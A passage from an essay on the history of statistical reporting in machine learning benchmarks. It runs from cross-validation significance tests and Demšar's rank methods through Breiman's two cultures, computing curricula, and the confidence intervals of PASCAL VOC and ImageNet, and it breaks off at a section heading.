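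Dietterich recommended the 5×2 test for algorithms fast enough to run ten times and McNemar's test for the rest. Twenty years later, *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gave much the same advice. Dietterich was modest about his evidence, which came from two algorithms and three datasets. He derived his own test from independence assumptions that he knew to be false, and he called all five tests "approximate, heuristic tests". The acceptable tests also detected little on small datasets. On a letter-recognition task, they found a gap of at least ten percentage points only about a third of the time.

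### The search for a better variance

Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio corrected the standard error instead of changing the design of the experiment. For J random splits, they replaced s/√J with

s√(1/J + n_test/n_train)

where the second fraction is the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set. With 30 splits that each use two thirds of the data for training, the ordinary standard error is 0.18s and the corrected one is 0.73s, four times as large. The correction also explains why the resampled t-test did so badly. More splits make the first term smaller and leave the second unchanged, so a researcher can't reduce the uncertainty indefinitely by dividing the same data again. Without the second term the standard error shrinks towards zero, and Dietterich had indeed found that adding splits produced more false positives.

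The correction is also an approximation, since it infers the correlation from the proportions of the split. In 2004 Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved that the variance of k-fold cross-validation has no unbiased estimator, which means that no formula applied to the results gives the right answer on average for all kinds of data and all algorithms.

If one algorithm leads another by about two points in each of ten cross-validation folds, it may really be two points better. Or the algorithms may be equally good, and a quirk of the shared data may have pushed all ten results the same way. The spread between the folds is small in both cases, so a single round of cross-validation cannot tell the two cases apart.

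An author who looked up how to put an error bar on a cross-validated score would have found several competing corrections and a proof that none could be exactly right in general. Researchers could still use a cautious approximation or, if they had enough data, a single held-out test set and the simple standard-error formula. Few papers used a separate test set, however. Demšar examined five years of papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and found that at most 13% of those comparing algorithms used one in any year.

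### Demšar's count

Demšar's survey included 174 papers from 1999 to 2003 that compared at least two classifiers or similar models. In each of the first four years, between 32% and 48% of the papers reported standard deviations or confidence intervals, and in the last year 19% did. Over the whole period, about 60 papers, or one in three, reported them.

Significance tests were less common than the literature about them might suggest. Each year, between 26% and 53% of the papers used some procedure for an overall comparison, but these procedures included plain averages and counts of wins. T-tests were almost the only significance tests, and even if no paper used more than one kind, they appeared in at most 37% of the papers in 1999 and 18% in 2003. The figures are rough because, as Demšar warned, some papers did not describe their methods clearly. Still, they show that leaving out error bars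 was already normal at a leading conference when most experiments were small and needed little computing power by today's standards.

### Ranking algorithms across datasets

Most of these papers compared algorithms on several datasets, which the tests in Dietterich's study were not designed for. Some authors ran a test on each dataset and counted only the significant wins. Demšar objected that this method would count no wins for an algorithm that beat another on a thousand datasets, each time by too little to be significant. Luck could explain any one of those wins, but hardly all thousand.

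He proposed treating each dataset as a single observation. The overlap between folds then doesn't affect the test, which uses only the variation between datasets, and these are usually independent. Since a gain of one point may mean different things on different datasets, he preferred tests that use ranks. For two algorithms he recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which NIST had applied to speakers in 1992. One of his examples compares C4.5 with a version whose minimum leaf size he had tuned, on 14 datasets. The test ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks for each version. The tuned version gets 93 and the original 12. The difference is significant if the smaller sum is 21 or less, as it is here.

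For more than two algorithms, he recommended the Friedman test, which ranks all of them on each dataset. His example has four versions of C4.5. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Four of the 14 datasets are enough to show the method, with ranks in brackets:

| Version of C4.5 | Iris | Liver disorders | Lymphography | Wine | Average rank on all 14 |
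|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.936 (1) | 0.661 (3) | 0.775 (4) | 0.957 (3) | 3.143 |
| Leaf size tuned | 0.931 (2.5) | 0.668 (2) | 0.838 (3) | 0.978 (1) | 2.000 |
| Pruning tuned | 0.916 (4) | 0.609 (4) | 0.866 (2) | 0.946 (4) | 2.893 |
| Both tuned | 0.931 (2.5) | 0.685 (1) | 0.875 (1) | 0.970 (2) | 1.964 |

If the versions were equally good, each would have an average rank of about 2.5. The Friedman statistic measures how far the averages R stray from that, for N datasets and k algorithms:

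χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × (ΣR² − k(k + 1)²/4) = 9.28

Demšar converts this into a more accurate statistic with a value of 3.69, above the threshold of 2.85, so the four versions are not all equally good. To find which ones differ, he calculates a critical difference, the smallest gap in average rank that counts as significant. For comparing every pair it is 1.25, but the largest gap, between the untuned version and the one with both settings tuned, is 1.18, so this comparison does not show which versions differ.

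A researcher who had planned to compare only the tuned versions with the untuned one would have had three comparisons to correct for instead of six. The critical difference would have been 1.16, and tuning both settings would have counted as a significant improvement. The result therefore depends on which comparisons the researcher planned, and a reader can't check that from the scores. García and Herrera (2008) proposed more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs.

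Demšar's tests suited the comparison that most papers made, but they did not require a range around any score. He assumed that each score was a reliable estimate and did not use its variance. An author could follow his advice and still publish a table of point estimates, with a test of the average ranks underneath. Ranks also hide the size of a gain. Tuning both settings raised the score by 0.100 and its rank by three places on the lymphography data, and by 0.024 and two places on the liver data.

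### The case against testing

Drummond argued in 2006 that the field had too much significance testing. He wrote that tests were part of any paper with a reasonable expectation of publication. Demšar's figures don't support that claim for ICML up to 2003, though practice may have differed elsewhere or changed soon afterwards. Drummond's objections to the tests themselves are stronger than his claim about how common they were.

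The usual null hypothesis is that two algorithms perform exactly equally, which is hardly ever true, so with enough data almost any difference becomes significant. Suppose two classifiers label a million items and exactly one of them is right on 20,000, the second on 10,200 and the first on 9,800. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.005, but the second classifier is only 0.04 percentage points better, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.07, and few users would care. The interval is more useful here than the test's verdict. It is also more useful for the 4-point gap on GPQA Diamond, which was not significant, because the interval of −0.4 to 8.4 shows that the improvement could be large.

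Drummond therefore wanted researchers to replace significance tests with confidence intervals. He expected this to show readers how small most gains were and to make authors more willing to explore how their algorithms worked.

Some of his other objections apply to intervals too. He complained that authors tuned their own algorithm and left the baseline at its default settings, a practice that Eamonn Keogh had called "crippling the strawman". He also doubted that the UCI data were random samples of anything. One DNA dataset had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, while the ratio in actual DNA is closer to 1 to 20. In these cases, an interval around the difference would be just as misleading as a p-value, though it would at least show the size of the difference.

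Daniel Berrar later extended the argument for intervals by objecting to the special treatment of 95% and proposing confidence curves, which show the intervals at every confidence level in one tent-shaped graph. For the 4-point gap, the 50% interval runs from 2.5 to 5.6 points, the 80% interval from 1.2 to 6.9, and the 99% interval from −1.7 to 9.8. A reader can see how well each possible difference fits the data without deciding whether the result is significant. Berrar acknowledged that many people use an interval only to check whether it contains zero, which throws away its advantage over a p-value.

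Neither proposal solved the problem that Bengio and Grandvalet had found. An interval needs a standard error, as a t-test does, and there was no fully reliable way to estimate one on small datasets with overlapping folds.

The statistician David Hand doubted the gains for a different reason. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), he argued that simple methods usually reach most of the achievable accuracy, and that the small further gains from sophisticated methods may disappear in real use, for example because the population has changed since the training data were collected or because the labels contain errors. A statistically significant improvement on a benchmark can then be useless to a bank that lends to next year's applicants. Hand's argument implies that a benchmark score is more uncertain than the usual formula indicates.

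Demšar had replied to the critics of significance tests in advance. He thought that tests gave some reassurance that a result was not random, if authors ran them correctly and drew cautious conclusions. He agreed that test results should not decide whether a paper gets published.

By 2009 Drummond and Japkowicz were comparing the field's testing habits to an addiction. They described a procedure that authors followed and reviewers accepted with little thought: cross-validate on many UCI datasets, run a t-test, and count the wins, losses and draws. Because they could not agree on how to fix these habits, they wrote much of the paper as a debate between two positions, "Revision" and "Reform".

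The Reform side comes closest to defending scores without any statistics. It cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford's remark that an experiment that needs statistics should have been a better experiment, and suggests that readers can judge graphs and tables for themselves. It also proposes generating unlimited artificial data to make statistical analysis unnecessary. Sampling error does shrink towards zero as the test set grows, but that doesn't justify reporting a bare score on a few hundred examples. Reform also wants to replace the single score with several measures and a reasoned argument about why a method works. A researcher who followed Drummond, Berrar or even Reform would have reported more about each result. Distrust of significance tests may have given some authors an excuse to leave them out, but these critics offered little support for doing so without a replacement.

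The Revision side blamed the ritual on ignorance. It wanted machine learning students to learn roughly as much statistics as researchers in psychology or economics do, so that they could choose a suitable test for each experiment. The Reform side replied that the benefit would not justify the effort.

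## What statisticians and computer scientists are taught

The Revision side assumed that machine learning researchers handled statistics badly because they had learned too little of it. Most of them did come from fields other than statistics. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) recalls that neural networks and decision trees attracted a new research community in the mid-1980s of "young computer scientists, physicists and engineers plus a few aging statisticians". These researchers judged a model by how well it predicted new data. Most statisticians had learned to judge models differently, and Breiman thought the newcomers had the better standard.

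### Breiman's two cultures

Leo Breiman left academic probability theory after seven years, worked as a consultant for thirteen, and joined the statistics department at Berkeley in 1980. One of his consulting projects was for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which wanted to predict whether a chemical compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments. Breiman built a decision tree with data on 25,000 compounds and tested it on another 5,000. It was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. When he described the method to a prominent Berkeley statistician, the man's first question was "What's the model for the data?"

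That was a natural question in what Breiman calls the data modelling culture. A statistician in this culture assumes a formula for how nature produces the data, including some random noise, and estimates the unknown numbers in it. Breiman's example is a study of sex discrimination in the salaries of a university's faculty. It treated each salary as a sum of contributions from gender and various measures of academic performance:

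y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + ε

Here y is the salary, each x is a characteristic of the person, each b is the weight of that characteristic, and ε is noise. If the formula is right, standard theory gives a standard error for every b. The weight for gender was significant at the 5% level, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman objected that such a result describes the formula, and that it describes the university only if the formula resembles the way the university set salaries. Researchers rarely checked this well.

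In the algorithmic modelling culture, researchers treat the mechanism as unknown and look for any program that predicts well on held-out data. Breiman guessed that 2% of statisticians belonged to this culture, and the Stanford statistician Bradley Efron replied that the share was much larger around Stanford. In *The Two Cultures*, Kass (2021) writes that computer scientists in the 1990s largely ignored traditional statistics and often succeeded anyway.

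Breiman's argument is not a reason to leave out error bars. He objected to standard errors that depend on a doubtful formula for how nature produces the data. The standard error of a test score needs no such formula, only test items that resemble a random sample, and Breiman notes that the theory of algorithmic modelling already assumes independent draws from one unknown distribution. In this respect, an error bar is easier to justify for a prediction score than for an estimate of gender's effect on salaries.

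### Why a test score can look like a fact

Nobody can look up the true weight of gender in a salary formula, so readers wonder how far off the estimate might be. They are less likely to doubt a test score, because anyone who runs the same decision tree on the same 5,000 compounds gets the same number of right answers. The score therefore seems exact, and a confidence interval seems unnecessary.

The score is a fact as a measure of what NIST calls benchmark accuracy. But the agency sampled thousands of other compounds every year, so it needed generalized accuracy, which it could only estimate. If the overall accuracy was 95%, the simple formula gives a 95% interval of ±0.6 percentage points. Breiman raised a similar issue about the salary study, whose data covered the entire faculty. He asked whether inference is justified when the sample is the whole population.

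Experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with planning comparisons, has terms for this distinction. As Williams explains, a fixed factor is something the experimenter wants to compare, such as two models or two drugs. A random factor takes values from a larger set, and the experimenter wants the conclusion to hold for the rest of the set too. For model i and test item j, the usual equation is

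zᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where z is the model's error on the item, μ is the overall average, α is the effect of the model, β is the difficulty of the item, and ε is what remains. An author who reports a bare score is in effect treating the items, and so the values of β, as fixed. In a paired comparison, β cancels out.

Machine learning papers often leave it unclear whether a score is meant to describe a method's performance on one dataset or in general. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical paper as contributing an engineering artefact, a method that reaches a certain accuracy on a certain dataset. New data can't refute that claim, because authors rarely describe the population behind a benchmark precisely enough for anyone to draw a second sample from it. Yet readers take the score as evidence that the method is good in general.

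Large test sets made the range easier to forget. Breiman mentions a program by Yali Amit and Donald Geman that misread 0.7% of 50,000 handwritten digits. The simple formula gives a range of ±0.07 percentage points, small enough that an author could reasonably leave it out. But the digits came from a collection written by just over 2,000 people, and one person's digits resemble each other. Differences between writers matter here, as differences between speakers did in the DARPA tests, so the real range is probably wider.

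Computer scientists did have the idea of a population. By the 1990s Vladimir Vapnik had derived limits on a classifier's error on an infinite test set, and Breiman credits this theory with producing one of the best prediction methods of the time. But a researcher could know the theory well and still report a test score without error bars.

### The replies from Cox and Efron

The British statistician David Cox disagreed with Breiman's main argument, but he reluctantly accepted that a purely empirical method could be better for tasks such as short-term economic forecasting. He pointed out that people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in the data. His examples were the future course in Britain of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, and the effect on cancer rates of using 10% fewer medical X-rays. A test set held out from the old data provides little evidence about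 either. Breiman agreed about these cases.

Cox thought significance tests and confidence intervals were useful guides as long as people didn't apply them mechanically. He wrote that they are often "lower bounds to real uncertainty" because they assume idealised conditions. Error bars on benchmarks often understate uncertainty for the same reason.

Efron's reply contains the clearest argument for treating a test score as an estimate. If drug A did better than drug B in a sample of 20 patients, he wrote, the statistical question is whether it would still do better if doctors tested all possible patients. Similarly, if one language model does better than another on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the question is whether it would still do better on all possible questions. Efron saw testing as a form of prediction, so he thought researchers who cared about prediction needed it.

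Efron also proposed a rule that new methods always look better than old ones. Researchers can cheat without meaning to, by choosing favourable examples or putting less effort into the old method. Breiman answered that he had gone to his first neural network conference in 1992 as a sceptic but was convinced by test results better than any he had seen. He wanted proof to be "concrete and convincing", and he thought good test accuracy was both. But an unfair comparison also produces concrete test scores, so his reply doesn't fully answer Efron.

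### What statistics departments neglected

Computer scientists may have learned too little statistics, but statisticians also learned little about how machine learning worked. Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* calls the common task framework the idea from machine learning "most lacking attention in today's statistical training". Donoho could not recall a major talk about it at a statistics conference or a research seminar.

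Donoho blames a long preference for theory. In 2001 William Cleveland, a statistician who had worked at Bell Labs, proposed that statistics departments give 20% of their effort to theory and the rest to work such as computing, teaching and joint projects with other fields. Donoho writes that at several departments he knew well, all the work would have fallen within the 20% for theory. Peng (2017) replied in *Thoughts on David Donoho's "Fifty Years of Data Science"* that efforts to broaden the field had to some extent failed.

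This may have affected reporting habits in two ways. The people best able to explain the uncertainty of a test score were mostly absent from the competitions that produced the scores. Newcomers could also do well in those competitions without statistics. They had to download a set of scripts, adjust them productively and submit the result to an automatic scorer, skills that Donoho compares to those of a laboratory scientist. "No math required," he adds. A student could learn all this without ever seeing a standard error, unless the scoring script printed one.

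### Ten hours of statistics

Computing societies publish guidelines on what undergraduates should learn. The latest, ACM/IEEE-CS/AAAI's *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (2024), divides the mathematics into core hours for everyone and further hours for more technical programmes:

| Subject | Core hours | Further hours |
|---|---|---|
| Calculus | 0 | 40 |
| Linear algebra | 5 | 35 |
| Statistics | 10 | 30 |
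| Probability | 11 | 29 |
| Discrete mathematics | 29 | 11 |

A standard one-term course is forty hours, so the statistics in the core amounts to a quarter of a course. The task force wanted students at least to recognise terms such as mean and standard deviation. According to ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024), every computer science graduate must know the core topics, while students who go further into artificial intelligence need many of the additional statistics topics.

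Computer science teachers consider statistics important, despite the small number of hours it gets. ACM's *Mathematical and Statistical Foundations (MSF)* (2023), a draft of the mathematics guidelines, reports a survey of nearly 600 of them in which statistics received a combined importance rating of 98% for industry careers and graduate study. But many students are unenthusiastic about mathematics, and some colleges limit how many courses a degree may require. The mathematics section of the 2013 guidelines was called "Discrete Structures", and its successor gave more prominence to probability and statistics because of fields such as machine learning.

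Confidence intervals are in the ten core hours, and students are expected to compute them. Hypothesis testing, which includes significance tests, is among the further topics. The September 2023 draft did not list it, and the final version has no learning outcome for it, although it has detailed ones for topics such as linear regression. Students learn cross-validation as a way to choose a model and avoid overfitting, which is fitting the training data too closely to predict well. The statistics unit does not list experimental design or paired comparisons.

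A graduate who had learned only the core could therefore put a range around 158 right answers out of 198, but might well not know how to compare two models on the same questions, or why ten cross-validation folds are not ten independent results. If lack of training were the main problem, papers should often give simple intervals but rarely make good comparisons. Good comparisons may well be rare, but simple intervals were not common either, since only about a third of the ICML papers that Demšar examined gave any standard deviation or confidence interval.

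However, the guidelines are weak evidence of what researchers were taught. They set a minimum, and the task force notes that many programmes require more statistics. The researchers whose papers Demšar surveyed were students decades before the 2023 version, and many researchers have a doctorate or a first degree in another subject. Physicists, who helped found the new community Breiman described, usually learn to attach uncertainties to measurements in their first laboratory courses.

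Textbooks may also have left a gap in what researchers learn. Williams writes that very few machine learning textbooks explain how to compare models, and that only one of the five papers he had reviewed for a recent leading conference compared models satisfactorily. Even if those five had been a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of satisfactory papers would run from 4% to 62%.

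Researchers could find guidance elsewhere. In 1995 Paul Cohen published *Empirical Methods for Artificial Intelligence*, a book on experimental design and hypothesis testing. A year later a group in Toronto released DELVE, a collection of datasets and testing software. DELVE's method was to train each algorithm on several separate training sets and score it on a common test set. It treated both the training sets and the test items as random factors, accounting for two sources of variation that most papers ignored. But Williams found that Cohen's book had little influence on how researchers compared learning methods, perhaps because it contained little about learning. DELVE's website appears not to have been updated for many years.

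### Psychology had the training

Psychology students usually have to take courses in statistics and research methods, and psychology researchers routinely report significance tests. But over the past decade or so, researchers have failed to reproduce many of the field's published findings. Hullman and colleagues compared the errors behind this replication crisis with those in machine learning and found that many were similar.

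One error is to draw conclusions from small, noisy samples. In the GPQA Diamond example, a gap has to exceed about 4.4 points to be significant. If the true gap were 2 points, any significant result in the right direction would be more than twice the true gap. A journal that published only significant results would therefore exaggerate the effect, even if every author had calculated correctly.

Another is to try several analyses and report only the one that gives the desired result. A psychologist who measures fifteen unrelated outcomes in an experiment with no real effect has a 54% chance of at least one significant result, by the same calculation as for Salzberg's 154 comparisons. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar practice in machine learning, where researchers often don't say how many models they trained before the one they report. The published score is then the best case rather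 than the performance a user should expect. Psychologists look for significant results and machine learning researchers look for record scores because those results get published.

Despite years of statistical training, psychologists have also made the mistake of treating test items as fixed. They may calculate how much a result varies between people but ignore how much it depends on the particular words or pictures in the experiment. This is called the fixed-effect fallacy. A confidence interval for an AI agent's score has a similar flaw if it accounts for variation between repeated runs but not for the choice of tasks.

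Hullman and colleagues warn that machine learning could end up with "the worst of both worlds" if researchers adopted significance tests to appear rigorous without understanding the tests' limits. They also criticise the belief that very large datasets make it unnecessary to state uncertainty. If a sample doesn't represent the population, collecting more data in the same way narrows the range around the wrong answer without making the answer more accurate.

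The comparison with psychology shows that training does not guarantee sound conclusions. It is weaker evidence on whether training makes researchers report uncertainty at all. Psychologists did report their tests, but both their courses and their journals encouraged them to, so the two influences are hard to separate.

### Why training is not enough

Breiman is a good test of the training explanation, because few people in machine learning knew more statistics. Yet his 2001 paper gives the test errors of his own method, random forests, without ranges. The omission hardly matters for most of his comparisons with single decision trees. On 5,000 images of letters, for instance, the error fell from 12.4% to 3.4%. Other gaps were smaller. On 2,007 images of handwritten ZIP code digits, random forests had an error rate of 6.2%, compared with 5.1% for a neural network designed for that dataset.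 Without using the item-by-item results, Breiman could have calculated in a minute that the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 2.5 points.

Training alone also cannot explain why habits changed. The researchers who ran t-tests and argued about them in the 1990s had much the same education as those who later published scores alone, and the guidelines have since added statistics. The field's rapid growth might have made a difference if it brought in many people who had learned the subject mainly by adjusting scripts. Training would then be part of the answer, but it would not explain why reviewers who knew the tests accepted papers without them.

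## ImageNet and the single leaderboard number, 2009 to 2017

Most of the papers in Demšar's survey tested algorithms on several small datasets and averaged the scores or counted the wins. Ten years later, the best-known result in machine learning was a single error rate on one large collection of photographs. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats both as the same practice, ranking algorithms by their performance on held-out test data. But the change of scale made the earlier significance tests hard to use. Dietterich's cross-validation tests require several training runs and Demšar's rank tests require several datasets, and an author with one large network and one large dataset had neither. McNemar's test needs only one run, but it also needs the rival system's answer on each test item.

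### PASCAL VOC and its gold cells

The PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge, or VOC, was an annual European competition in recognising objects in photographs that ran until 2012. Entrants had to say which photographs contained each of 20 kinds of object, such as buses or potted plants, and in a harder task also where the objects were. For each kind, a system ranked its answers by confidence. The organisers gave each of the system's 20 rankings a score called average precision, which is high when the correct answers are near the top.

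The organisers of the Pascal challenge released the answers to the 2007 test images. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, mentions some evidence that researchers then chose their settings on the test data and reported only the best result. From 2008, the organisers kept the answers private and scored entries on their own server.

The 2012 results tables showed the highest score for each kind of object in gold and the second highest in silver. For finding buses, the University of Amsterdam got gold with 57.1 and the University of Missouri got silver with 56.5. The test images probably contained only about 600 buses, so it was hard to know whether the Amsterdam system was really better.

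To check such gaps, Everingham and colleagues used the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by redrawing the test data. A program draws n images at random, with replacement, from the n test images, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then rescores both systems on the new set and records the difference. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. The comparison is paired because both systems are scored on the same redrawn images. The program can also record each system's rank in each repetition. For buses, the 95% range of ranks was first to second for both Amsterdam and Missouri.

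The PASCAL VOC organisers then made a second set of tables that marked in gold every system that did not differ significantly from the leader. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues (2013) report in *Assessing the Significance of Performance Differences on the PASCAL VOC Challenges* that two systems often shared the lead in object detection, and three or four in segmentation. They warn that "one should not over-interpret small differences in evaluation scores". The organisers had raised the question of significance as early as 2007, but they published this note a year after the last challenge.

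### AlexNet's margin

ImageNet is a database of labelled photographs that Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009. The annual challenge based on it ran from 2010 to 2017, and its main task was to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the 2012 edition had 1.43 million images, compared with fewer than 22,000 in VOC. About 1.2 million were for training, 50,000 for validation (choosing settings), and 100,000 for a test set whose labels the organisers kept secret.

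Each photograph had one label, even if it showed several things. A system could therefore name five categories, and its answer was right if the label was among them. The top-5 error rate was the share of photographs the system got wrong, a single number for the whole test.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet competition with AlexNet, an eight-layer neural network. Its error rate was 16.4%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. Even without comparing the two systems image by image, the standard error of that difference is only about 0.18 percentage points. The margin was more than fifty standard errors, so researchers could see without a significance test that AlexNet was better on such photographs.

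The result also changed opinions. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' views, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and says minds began to change only after striking results on a benchmark that everyone understood. By 2014 all the top entries relied heavily on networks of this type, and the best error rate had fallen to 6.7%. Researchers in those years saw a long dispute settled correctly by scores without error bars, which may have made error bars seem less important.

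### Intervals from the organisers, bare scores from the entrants

The ImageNet organisers also published confidence intervals. Russakovsky and colleagues adopted the bootstrap from VOC, with at least 20,000 redrawn test sets for each system, and reported 99.9% intervals. These are some of their results for systems that used only the supplied training data:

| Year and place | System | Top-5 error | 99.9% interval |
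|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, first | AlexNet | 16.42% | 16.04–16.80% |
| 2012, second | ISI | 26.17% | 25.71–26.65% |
| 2012, third | VGG (Oxford) | 26.98% | 26.53–27.43% |
| 2012, fourth | XRCE | 27.06% | 26.60–27.52% |
| 2014, first | GoogLeNet | 6.66% | 6.40–6.92% |
| 2014, second | VGG (Oxford) | 7.32% | 7.05–7.60% |
| 2014, third | MSRA (Microsoft) | 8.06% | 7.78–8.34% |
| 2014, fourth | Andrew Howard | 8.11% | 7.83–8.39% |

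The winner's lead over the runner-up was significant at this strict level in every year from 2012 to 2014. The order of the lower places was less certain. Third and fourth place were 0.08 points apart in 2012 and 0.05 in 2014, and their intervals overlapped almost completely.

The entrants' own best-known papers, on AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG and the 2015 winner, ResNet, all report their ImageNet error rates as point estimates, without such intervals. Four famous papers are not a representative sample, but two of them are informative because they do report a range for smaller datasets.

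The VGG paper, by Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman, reports 92.7% ± 0.5 for Caltech-101, an older collection of 101 categories, but gives no range for ImageNet or VOC. Zisserman knew about the bootstrap, since he had helped to organise VOC and co-written the 2013 warning about small differences. He and Simonyan seem to have followed the convention of each dataset. Researchers customarily divided Caltech-101 at random several times and reported the mean and standard deviation over the splits. ImageNet and VOC each came with one fixed split, so this custom did not apply to them.

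"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", the Microsoft paper that introduced ResNet, reports results from five training runs of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images. It lists the best run's error, 6.43%, before the mean of 6.61% and standard deviation of 0.16. It gives no comparable figures for its ImageNet networks, which took much more computation to train.

### Sampling error on 50,000 images

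One good reason to leave out the interval was that it had become very small. Many authors reported results on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels were public. For a network that gets 75% of them right, the standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25/50,000) ≈ 0.0019

or about 0.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval is ±0.4. The same calculation for the first model on GPQA Diamond gave ±5.6. In a paired comparison the uncertainty is smaller still. If exactly one of two networks is right on 10% of the images, a gap of 0.3 points between them is already significant. Russakovsky and colleagues remark that with so many images "even minor differences in accuracy are statistically significant".

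An author who had gained two points on ImageNet could therefore reasonably skip calculating an interval. This explanation works less well for VOC, whose test set had thousands of images but only a few hundred examples of most objects. The 95% interval for the winning bus detector ran from 54.0 to 60.2. The explanation also doesn't account for why authors kept leaving out intervals when they later moved to language benchmarks with a few hundred questions, unless they did so out of habit.

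The small interval also depends on treating the 1,000 categories as fixed. When the organisers asked whether large objects were easier to find than small ones, they resampled categories instead of images. Using the best result any entry had achieved for each category, they got a 95% interval of 37.5% to 59.5% for large objects. The interval was this wide because only six categories remained in that group. Resampling all 1,000 would give a far narrower interval, but a user with other kinds of object still faces more uncertainty than ±0.4 points.

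Reusing the same test images could add further error. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, statisticians recommended keeping test sets locked away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. Its author, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Retests on new images found that ImageNet rankings mostly stayed the same.

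### Retraining and tuning

The bootstrap on ImageNet resamples the test images but keeps the trained network the same. That was enough to choose a competition winner. But the papers proposed new designs, so their readers also needed to know how much the scores would change if someone retrained the same design or put more effort into tuning the rival.

In 2014, whether GoogLeNet or VGG came out ahead depended on how many networks each combined. Both competition entries averaged the predictions of seven networks, and GoogLeNet won by 0.66 points, nearly six standard errors even if the two error rates are treated as independent. In their paper, Simonyan and Zisserman also compared single networks, and VGG had an error rate of 7.0% to GoogLeNet's 7.9%. That difference is also far too large to be sampling error, but it favors VGG. After the deadline, they combined two of their better networks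 and reached 6.8%, which reduced the gap to GoogLeNet's seven networks to about 0.1 points, roughly one standard error.

| Comparison on the ImageNet test set | VGG | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Competition entries, seven networks each | 7.3% | 6.7% |
| One network each | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Two VGG networks after the deadline, seven GoogLeNet networks | 6.8% | 6.7% |

These numbers are all correct, and each has a standard error below 0.1 points. But a reader who saw only the official ranking, with its narrow confidence intervals, would still have been too confident that GoogLeNet was the better design.

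Random seeds are another source of variation that the interval omits. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) argues that differences between seeds can exceed reported gains, and researchers began to measure them systematically in 2017. In 2014, an author could have published a correct 95% interval of ±0.4 points without knowing whether a second training run would reproduce a half-point gain.

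### Was retraining too expensive?

Measuring that variation takes several training runs, and each run had become long. AlexNet took five to six days to train on two graphics processors. A VGG network took two to three weeks on four, so five runs would have taken ten to fifteen weeks on the same machine. A university group with one such machine would have had to give up most of a year's other experiments to repeat two or three designs.

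The ResNet paper supports this explanation. It reports variation between repeated runs on CIFAR-10, which took little compute, but does not repeat the ImageNet experiment, which took much more. The researchers knew about this variation, so unawareness cannot explain why they did not repeat the ImageNet experiment.

Many leading teams trained several networks for ImageNet and combined them to raise their score. The official AlexNet result averaged five similar networks, which reduced the error from 18.2% for one network to 16.4%. The GoogLeNet team trained seven versions of its network, six of them with the same architecture. It could have published the spread of the individual scores without any further training. The spread would have been only a rough guide to the uncertainty of the combined entry, since averaging evens out some of the differences, but it would have shown how much one network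 varied.

The cost of training is a good explanation only for the lack of error bars that cover retraining large models. It doesn't explain why papers omit sampling error, which an author can calculate from a single run, or why most of the papers in Demšar's survey gave no range when training was much cheaper.

### Tables that sort by score

Authors of research papers commonly print the best result in each column in bold, a plainer version of VOC's gold cells, so a lead of 0.1 points gets the same emphasis as a lead of ten. The ImageNet organisers also put the winners in bold in their table of confidence intervals. In *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2024) use a meta-analysis of computational linguistics papers to criticise what they call the field's growing obsession with such tables. Their objections are broader than missing error bars and include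 environmental damage and the influence of commerce.

Public leaderboards made the ranking permanent. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four components of a benchmark that tests predictions: the learning problem, the divided dataset, the metric and a public leaderboard. Like Donoho's list, this one includes no measure of uncertainty.

Kaggle, a company founded in 2010, runs prize competitions in this format. During a contest, entrants usually see their scores on one part of the test data, but the final ranking uses another part they haven't seen. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, argue that competitions are the best way to test generative AI. Hiding the data removes a serious bias by protecting the result against tuning to the test set, but it doesn't show whether first and second place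 differ by more than chance. Papers with Code, a website that ran from 2018 to 2025, built similar leaderboards from thousands of published papers. Each benchmark had a table of results sorted by score and a graph of successive records.

In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang compare this culture to competitive sport. They draw on three historical cases: a dataset of handwritten characters that researchers shared in the 1960s, DARPA's common task framework, and the Netflix Prize. In 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars for a 10% improvement in predicting its customers' film ratings. Two teams finished in 2009 with the same error to four decimal places, and the prize went to the team that had submitted its entry twenty minutes earlier. Submission time is a fair way to break a tie for a prize, but it isn't evidence of which method predicts better. The three cases can show how the custom developed,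 but not how many researchers were thinking about rank when they left out an error bar.

Sorting by score made it easy to leave out uncertainty, but a website can still print a range beside each score, or mark systems with close scores as "same", as NIST had done in 1992.

### Reviewers and the new best score

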